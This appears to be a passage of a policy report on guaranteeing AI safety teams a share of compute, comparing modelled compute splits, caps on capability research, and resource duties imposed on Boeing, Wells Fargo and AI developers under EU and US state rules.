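| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51.0% |

A fixed share achieves nearly three-quarters of the reduction from 75% to 51%. Most of the rest comes from spending the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less when the lab takes their compute early, since it has weaker models and fewer chips then.

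### Who should give up the chips

Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer. In the main case, a chip taken from capability research reduces danger 25% more than one taken from customers. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how many of the lab's research chips can serve customers once it has finished. If all of them can do so immediately, finishing early is valuable, and the chips for safety work should come from customers. If none of them can, delay does customers little harm, and some should come from capability research too. The answer changes when customers would receive about 64% of compute after the lab finishes.

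The better source of extra safety compute also depends on the lab's starting split. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it causes little delay, and it becomes the better source. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. On those figures, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

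### The assumptions behind the fall to 51%

The 75% starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%.

Gan's result depends mostly on the assumption that safety research succeeds. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing at its usual share, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research therefore removes about 64% of all later danger. Nobody has evidence that alignment research is this productive, and Gan calls the figure a modelling choice.

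Extra compute helps much less than extra time. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Under the same assumptions, raising the share from 5% to a third would take nearly seven times the compute and speed up learning by 79%.

The model also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. The lab's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, but with a constant 5% for safety, its researchers learn no more per month at the end than at the start. The model therefore can't show whether a percentage is better than an absolute floor.

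Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the regulator, who can see what every chip is doing, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because an expert AI that people still control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues after that period, the chance of catastrophe is still 99% under one of the fixed splits Gan tested.

### Fixing the shares before anyone knows what works

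A regulator would have to choose a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Gan tested fixed splits under 13 assumptions about that productivity. In ten of them, safety work did not advance capability, and the regulator lost almost nothing by committing early. With the 11.5% limit, the chosen split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best split for a regulator who knew the true productivity.

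If safety work doesn't affect capability, customers lose the same amount under a given split whether the research succeeds or fails, so the regulator knows in advance which splits keep that loss acceptable. Among those, the same splits tend to be best whatever the productivity. But this result only compares fixed splits with one another, so it leaves out the 6.7 points that a fixed split loses because it can't put more compute into safety early on.

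In the other three cases, safety work also advanced capability, and committing early could lead to a loss of up to 5.9 points. Such work gives customers better models sooner, so a regulator who had known about it could have required more safety research. Learning whether safety work had this side effect was enough to avoid the whole loss, but learning whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce it. This is a good argument for spending money on classifying research projects properly.

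### Capping capability research instead

A rule can also limit the work that creates the danger. Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

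A cap on capability work doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute. Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a milder example in which capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse filters and 7 to research that doesn't advance capability. That research ends up with 11% of all compute and about 37% of research compute, more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. Its share of research compute is that high mainly because capability research has shrunk. A lab could obey the same cap and give all 46 points to customers.

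The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that a company use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute with a progressive tax below it. A tax lets a company pay for the research it values most, but a lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might pay the tax rather than cut any research.

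Another option is to delay the use of new models inside the lab. Under a nine-month lag, for instance, staff could only do AI research with models at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both. For a safety team's budget, a cap is clearly more useful, because a lag doesn't take chips away from capability research.

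The AI Futures Project objects to constant percentages because most of the delay they produce comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. Gan, by contrast, finds that a lab that cuts capability research should do so mostly at the start. But Gan's main case assumes that safety researchers learn no faster with better models. The best plan would move safety compute later relative to customers' compute only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. That is quite possible if agents take over much of the work.

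### Relabelling and work that does both

A minimum safety budget gives managers a reason to label other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code from research done with their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what kind of research it was.

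Publishing everything would also make some of the best safety research impossible. A lab won't test its newest training method in public, so its safety researchers would have to work with older code and might miss problems in the model it is about to release. The AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve redactions. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capability research, and raise it towards 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety results.

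Publication doesn't stop a company from moving existing costs into the protected budget. Misuse filters, security and customer support for banned accounts all prevent some harm, and a lab could meet much of a 25% floor by counting them. A remedy based on the FDA's trigger would be to record what the lab spends on each activity before the floor begins and count only spending above that level.

Some genuine safety work will also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that a 25% safety allocation speeds up capability progress as much as if the lab put another 5% of its compute into capability research. That doubles the effective amount of capability research at a lab restricted to 5%, but adds less than a tenth at a lab that already puts in 64%. Mixed research is therefore a serious problem for a tight cap on capability research, but a minor one for a minimum safety budget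 alone.

### Waste, and too few people

A guaranteed budget can also pay for bad research. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, 1% of its compute costs roughly $180 million a year. Raising safety research's share from 4% to 25% would divert almost $4 billion a year of compute from other uses. If the extra experiments taught researchers very little, customers and shareholders would have good reason to complain.

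For people who want to slow AI development, even a wasteful minimum budget for safety does some good, because a chip running a pointless safety experiment isn't training a more capable model. But a lab that wants only to slow down could give the chips to customers, who would get some use out of them.

The shortage of qualified people is a more practical objection. By Epoch AI's median estimate, a quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 425,000 H100-equivalents. If all the roughly 620 people then doing technical safety work anywhere had joined OpenAI, each would have had nearly 700 chips, worth about $15 million a year at $2.50 per chip per hour. Very few researchers have enough good ideas to use that much compute well.

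AI agents have weakened this objection since 2023, but the shortage is now of people who can tell whether the results are sound. A minimum share that started at 5% and rose over two or three years would give labs time to train them, although compute that triples every year would still grow faster than any safety team.

A lab that can't use its full share could give some of it away. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which are far shorter on chips than the labs are. At the end of 2025, 0.01% of OpenAI's compute was about 170 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of the free cluster that the Center for AI Safety runs for researchers.

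## Resource duties set by regulators and courts

A lab that sets its own minimum budget for safety can lower that minimum in a bad quarter. Regulators and prosecutors have tried to take that choice away from companies in other industries. Some impose a general duty to give an oversight function adequate resources, while others set an amount the company must spend. In a few cases, they have stopped a business from growing until its controls improved, without specifying how much it had to spend on them.

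### What prosecutors ask about budgets

American prosecutors investigating a company look at the staff whose job was to keep it within the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions to help them decide whether to bring charges, how large a penalty to seek and whether the company needs an outside monitor. One of its three main questions is whether the compliance programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively".

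Prosecutors ask whether managers have ever refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They also ask how compliance compares with other important departments in pay, rank and access to decision-makers, and how quickly its staff leave.

In September 2024 the US Department of Justice added a subsection on proportionate resource allocation to its compliance guidance, a change that Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) highlights. Prosecutors now compare the technology and resources a company uses to find business opportunities with those it uses to detect risks. A bank would do badly on this comparison if it chose its customers with new software but looked for money laundering with ten-year-old software.

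These questions might be awkward for an AI lab. A prosecutor with OpenAI's records from 2023 and 2024, for example, could read each flex request that Superalignment made and the reason for each refusal. But the questions matter only in a criminal investigation, and underfunding alignment research isn't a crime. They also concern staff who prevent lawbreaking, so a lab with many compliance lawyers could answer every question well and still give its safety team very little compute.

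The guidance sets no minimum, and the reward for a good programme is uncertain. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company starts with a culpability score of 5, which makes its fine one to two times a base amount. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, which lowers the fine to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base. On a base of $100 million, the minimum fine falls by $60 million. But the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction. Companies with strong programmes often avoid prosecution, so the count understates the benefit. Even so, courts grant the reduction only about once every three years, so an executive planning next year's budget won't give it much weight.

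### Boeing's $455 million

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy but agreed to defer the case if, among other things, it built a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. The deal set no minimum spending on the programme. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to design, implement and enforce such a programme.

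Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would plead guilty and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety during three years of probation. The department said this was about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on compliance in 2024. That works out to roughly $152 million a year instead of $87 million, an increase of $65 million.

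A federal judge rejected the plea in December 2024, mainly because of how the government would choose Boeing's outside monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) replaced the plea the following May. It kept the $455 million but dropped the guilty plea, and it had Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead of a government-selected monitor. At least twice a year, the company has to show prosecutors what it has spent, and the consultant's fees don't count toward the $455 million.

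When the deal was still a proposal, Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether money Boeing had already spent would count. The signed deal counts spending back to 24 July 2024, ten months before the signing. The bigger weakness is that the 75% increase was measured against compliance spending alone, while Boeing can also count spending on quality and safety toward the $455 million. The 2025 investment clause sets only a total, with no baseline. An aircraft maker spends heavily on quality anyway, and Boeing was under pressure to spend more after the door plug blew out in January 2024, so some of the money would probably have gone on the same things without a settlement. The law on drug user fees deals with this problem by comparing spending with an earlier year.

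The sum is also small for a company of Boeing's size. Spread over the roughly 34 months the agreement covers, it comes to about $160 million a year, or 0.24% of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The same amount would be about 0.9% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in early 2026.

No court has decided whether $455 million is enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the district court dismissed the charge in November 2025. The judge doubted that the agreement would hold Boeing to account, but concluded that he couldn't refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it. Families of people killed in the two crashes appealed. In March 2026 the appeals court held that the law on victims' rights gave it no jurisdiction to review the substance of the dismissal, and in May it declined to rehear the case. The Justice Department alone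 decides whether Boeing has fallen short, and if it has, the department can extend the agreement by up to a year or prosecute.

### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

In 2016 the public learned that staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank paid $185 million in penalties that year, and more scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) said it would restrict the bank's growth until the bank had improved its governance and controls enough.

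The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets, averaged over two quarters, at their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. It required the bank's board to submit a plan within 60 days that would, among other things, give the risk management function the "requisite stature, authority, and resources", but it set no dollar amount for those resources. To get the cap lifted, the bank had to get its plans approved, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts, all to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.

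The order required that review to be finished by 30 September 2018. The limit ended in June 2025. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that executives had expected to finish in about a year but had underestimated how many problems they would find. In one branch, a manager looking into a customer's complaint found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bags had piled up because the bank had no adequate system for making sure that staff processed deposits quickly. Wells Fargo had thousands of procedures to check for gaps like this. An executive responsible for a repair had to defend it before a panel, which scored it from 1 to 100 and sent back work that scored too low.

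Wells Fargo added about 10,000 people to its risk and control groups, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, and spent about $2.5 billion more on those areas in 2024 than in 2018. The bank's total headcount fell from 272,000 to 218,000 between 2019 and 2024, so risk and control staff became a much larger share of its workforce.

The growth limit helps explain why executives paid for this. Levitt reports an estimate that Wells Fargo missed $36 billion in profits over seven years, or about $430 million a month, because it couldn't grow as its main rivals did. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* calculates that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely moved. Hiring 1,000 more risk staff at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, so if they could end the limit a month sooner, the added profit would more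 than cover a year of their salaries. The head of a trading business that can't expand has good reason to want them hired, just as a drug company's sales director wants enough quality reviewers to release the stock in the warehouse.

Wells Fargo was under other pressures besides the limit on its growth. It had a new chief executive from late 2019, and regulators closed 14 separate enforcement orders between 2019 and early 2026, many of which would have required hiring anyway. The staffing figures also come from the chief executive's letter to shareholders. Still, Wells Fargo kept increasing its risk spending for as long as it couldn't grow, while TD Bank kept its compliance budget flat for years after a $37.5 million fine.

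The limit also hurt people who had nothing to do with the scandals. When the government asked banks to distribute emergency loans to small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before it reached the limit. The Federal Reserve loosened the limit for those loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

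Wells Fargo and its regulator also needed months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy. David Zaring, a law scholar at the Wharton School, told American Banker (*Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*) that judgements about good and bad risk management are subjective, which makes them a dangerous legal basis for such a harsh penalty. His point would apply even more strongly to AI, where experts disagree about which controls work at all.

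The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review. Wells Fargo reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that its assets grew 11% during 2025 and that it can now give more time and resources to innovation and client service. Whether the bank still has most of those 10,000 people in 2030 will show if the limit changed how it sets budgets or mostly made it pay for a very long repair.

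### The EU code's resource measure

Of the rules for AI developers, the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice comes closest to legally entitling safety teams to computing power. ASIS International summarises one measure as requiring companies to give the people responsible for managing risk the resources to do it: "human, financial, access to information and knowledge, and computational". A lab would fall short of this measure if it paid its testers well but gave them no computing power, or if it gave them computing power but no access to its newest model.

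The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the amount of resources to be appropriate to the risk, meaning "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing it. Companies can meet that test by following best practice, which the code defines partly by what AI developers accept. If every large lab gave safety 5% of its research compute, a lab that did the same would have a reasonable defence, even if 5% was not enough.

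Other parts of the code may do more to help a safety team get compute. Companies' tests of their models have to be rigorous and reproducible, and one suggested way to show rigour is to run a test several times under different conditions. If a test takes 2,000 chips for a month, three runs in the same month take 6,000. The head of testing can take that number to an executive, who would find it harder to dismiss than a general appeal for more resources. Under the code, companies also have to keep a record of their key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, on request. An official could reasonably treat a refusal to fund a dangerous-capability test as one of those decisions.

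Signing the code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies signed at the start. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the code, but they can show compliance in other ways.

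Under the Act, the Commission can demand information, examine a model, order its recall and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning at the rate Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, 3% would be nearly $1 billion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement, so there is hardly any record yet. The Commission would also have to base a fine on a breach of the Act, and following the code's measures is only one accepted way to comply. Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That gives labs a reason to sign, but a regulator that trusts signatories may be slow to check whether they have budgeted for the code's measures.

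### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none appears to require a lab to spend or set aside a particular amount for safety, or to hire a particular number of safety staff. The summary of the main duties below draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for Illinois, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

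| Law | In force from | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

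SB 53 could protect resources indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty. A lab that promised in its framework to give testers 2,000 chips for a month before each major release would have a legal reason to deliver them. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the chips for such a test would cost $3.6 million, so it would be cheaper to skip the test and pay the fine.

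The same provision may discourage labs from making such promises, because their lawyers will prefer commitments that nobody can prove they broke. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework promises a specific amount, so either company could halve its safety team's compute without obviously breaking its own rules.

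The Illinois audits may eventually give these promises more force. An auditor who comes back every year can ask why a test took ten days last time and three days this time, a change that a published framework would never show. The effect will depend largely on whether auditors have to examine staffing and compute or only confirm that the company followed its written procedures.

### Capacity or paperwork

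Reporting deadlines create work for staff. Under the EU code, a company has two days to send a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Some of this is valuable safety work, since the company has to find out why the model acted as it did, but the rest is drafting, checking and legal review.

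A law that only adds reporting duties could leave a lab with a larger safety department but less safety research. If a safety team of twenty assigns four people to reports, it has sixteen left for everything else unless the lab hires more. Managers will tend to staff the reports first, because a regulator can easily prove that a report was late, while nobody outside the lab knows which experiments it didn't run.

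California hospitals provide a good test of a firmer rule, because since 2004 they have been required to have a minimum number of nurses for each patient. In *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) found that hospitals below the standard hired more nurses per patient, but the two measures of patient safety they studied did not improve more there than at other hospitals. Other researchers have found lower death rates where nurses care for fewer patients, though those hospitals may also be better in other ways. A numerical minimum can raise staffing, but the extra staff may not prevent harm, and this would be harder to check at AI labs because their measures of harm are much worse than hospitals'.

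Wells Fargo shows how much longer it takes to change controls than documents. In 2016 regulators twice rejected its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in a crisis, and the Federal Reserve barred it from making certain acquisitions. The bank produced an acceptable version within months. It took over seven years to satisfy the 2018 order, which required controls that worked in thousands of procedures and outside experts to check them.

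Boeing meets its $455 million requirement by proving that it spent the money, and its consultant assesses the compliance programme separately. A regulator of AI labs could test capacity more directly by giving a lab's testers a model with a planted flaw, such as a tendency to hide one ability, and checking whether they find it within a month using their normal staff and chips. A lab that had cut its testing budget too far would probably fail, even if its paperwork was good. The exercise would work less well for alignment research, because nobody knows how to plant a realistic version of the problem.

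### The case against mandated spending

A regulator who sets a minimum has to choose the right number, and companies may treat that number as enough even when it's too low. Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes, though at first they could instead explain why they hadn't. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies below 2% spent more under the law, while large companies that had been spending above 2% cut back. A legal minimum of 5% for AI safety could likewise lead a lab that had been giving 8% to cut back.

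Companies can also meet a spending minimum by letting costs rise. American health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums from individual policies on medical care and related improvements, or refund the difference. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that the rule raised claims costs for individual policies by about 7% and left premiums unchanged. An AI lab could similarly inflate its reported safety spending by charging its safety team the full customer price for computing that costs the company much less. A minimum set in chip-hours would prevent that, but wasteful experiments would still count as much as good ones.

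Opponents also argue that a spending rule in one country raises costs for labs there but not for their rivals abroad, and that a fixed sum is hardest on small developers. The state laws partly avoid the burden on small developers by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The disadvantage against foreign rivals is harder to avoid, although setting aside a few per cent of compute handicaps a lab much less than a shortage of chips does.

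A growth limit avoids most of these objections because the company decides how to spend the money and has good reason not to waste it. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent would be to hold research compute at its current level until outside reviewers accepted the lab's controls. That would be far harsher than the limit on Wells Fargo, because a lab whose compute triples every year would have a third of its planned research compute after one year and a ninth after two. Regulators might hesitate to use such a severe penalty on a company they regarded as important to national security, and executives would know that. The reviewers would also need a standard for adequate controls, and the Federal Reserve and Wells Fargo struggled to agree on one even for banking.

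Dario Amodei has proposed five principles for federal law that would have a similar effect. They include risk assessments, audits, and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. None of the five is a spending requirement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a company that obeys such a law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

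Liability can work as a resource duty without a regulator setting an amount. American courts sometimes judge care by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that test, a company would be negligent if it refused to spend $4 million a year on a control that prevented $10 million a year in expected losses, and its refused budget requests would be evidence against it. A head of safety who put those figures in writing would be hard to ignore. But nobody at a lab has reliable odds of an accident, and a victim would have to prove those odds afterwards. The damage from the worst accidents could also exceed everything the company owns, and liability beyond that amount gives it no further reason to spend on safety.
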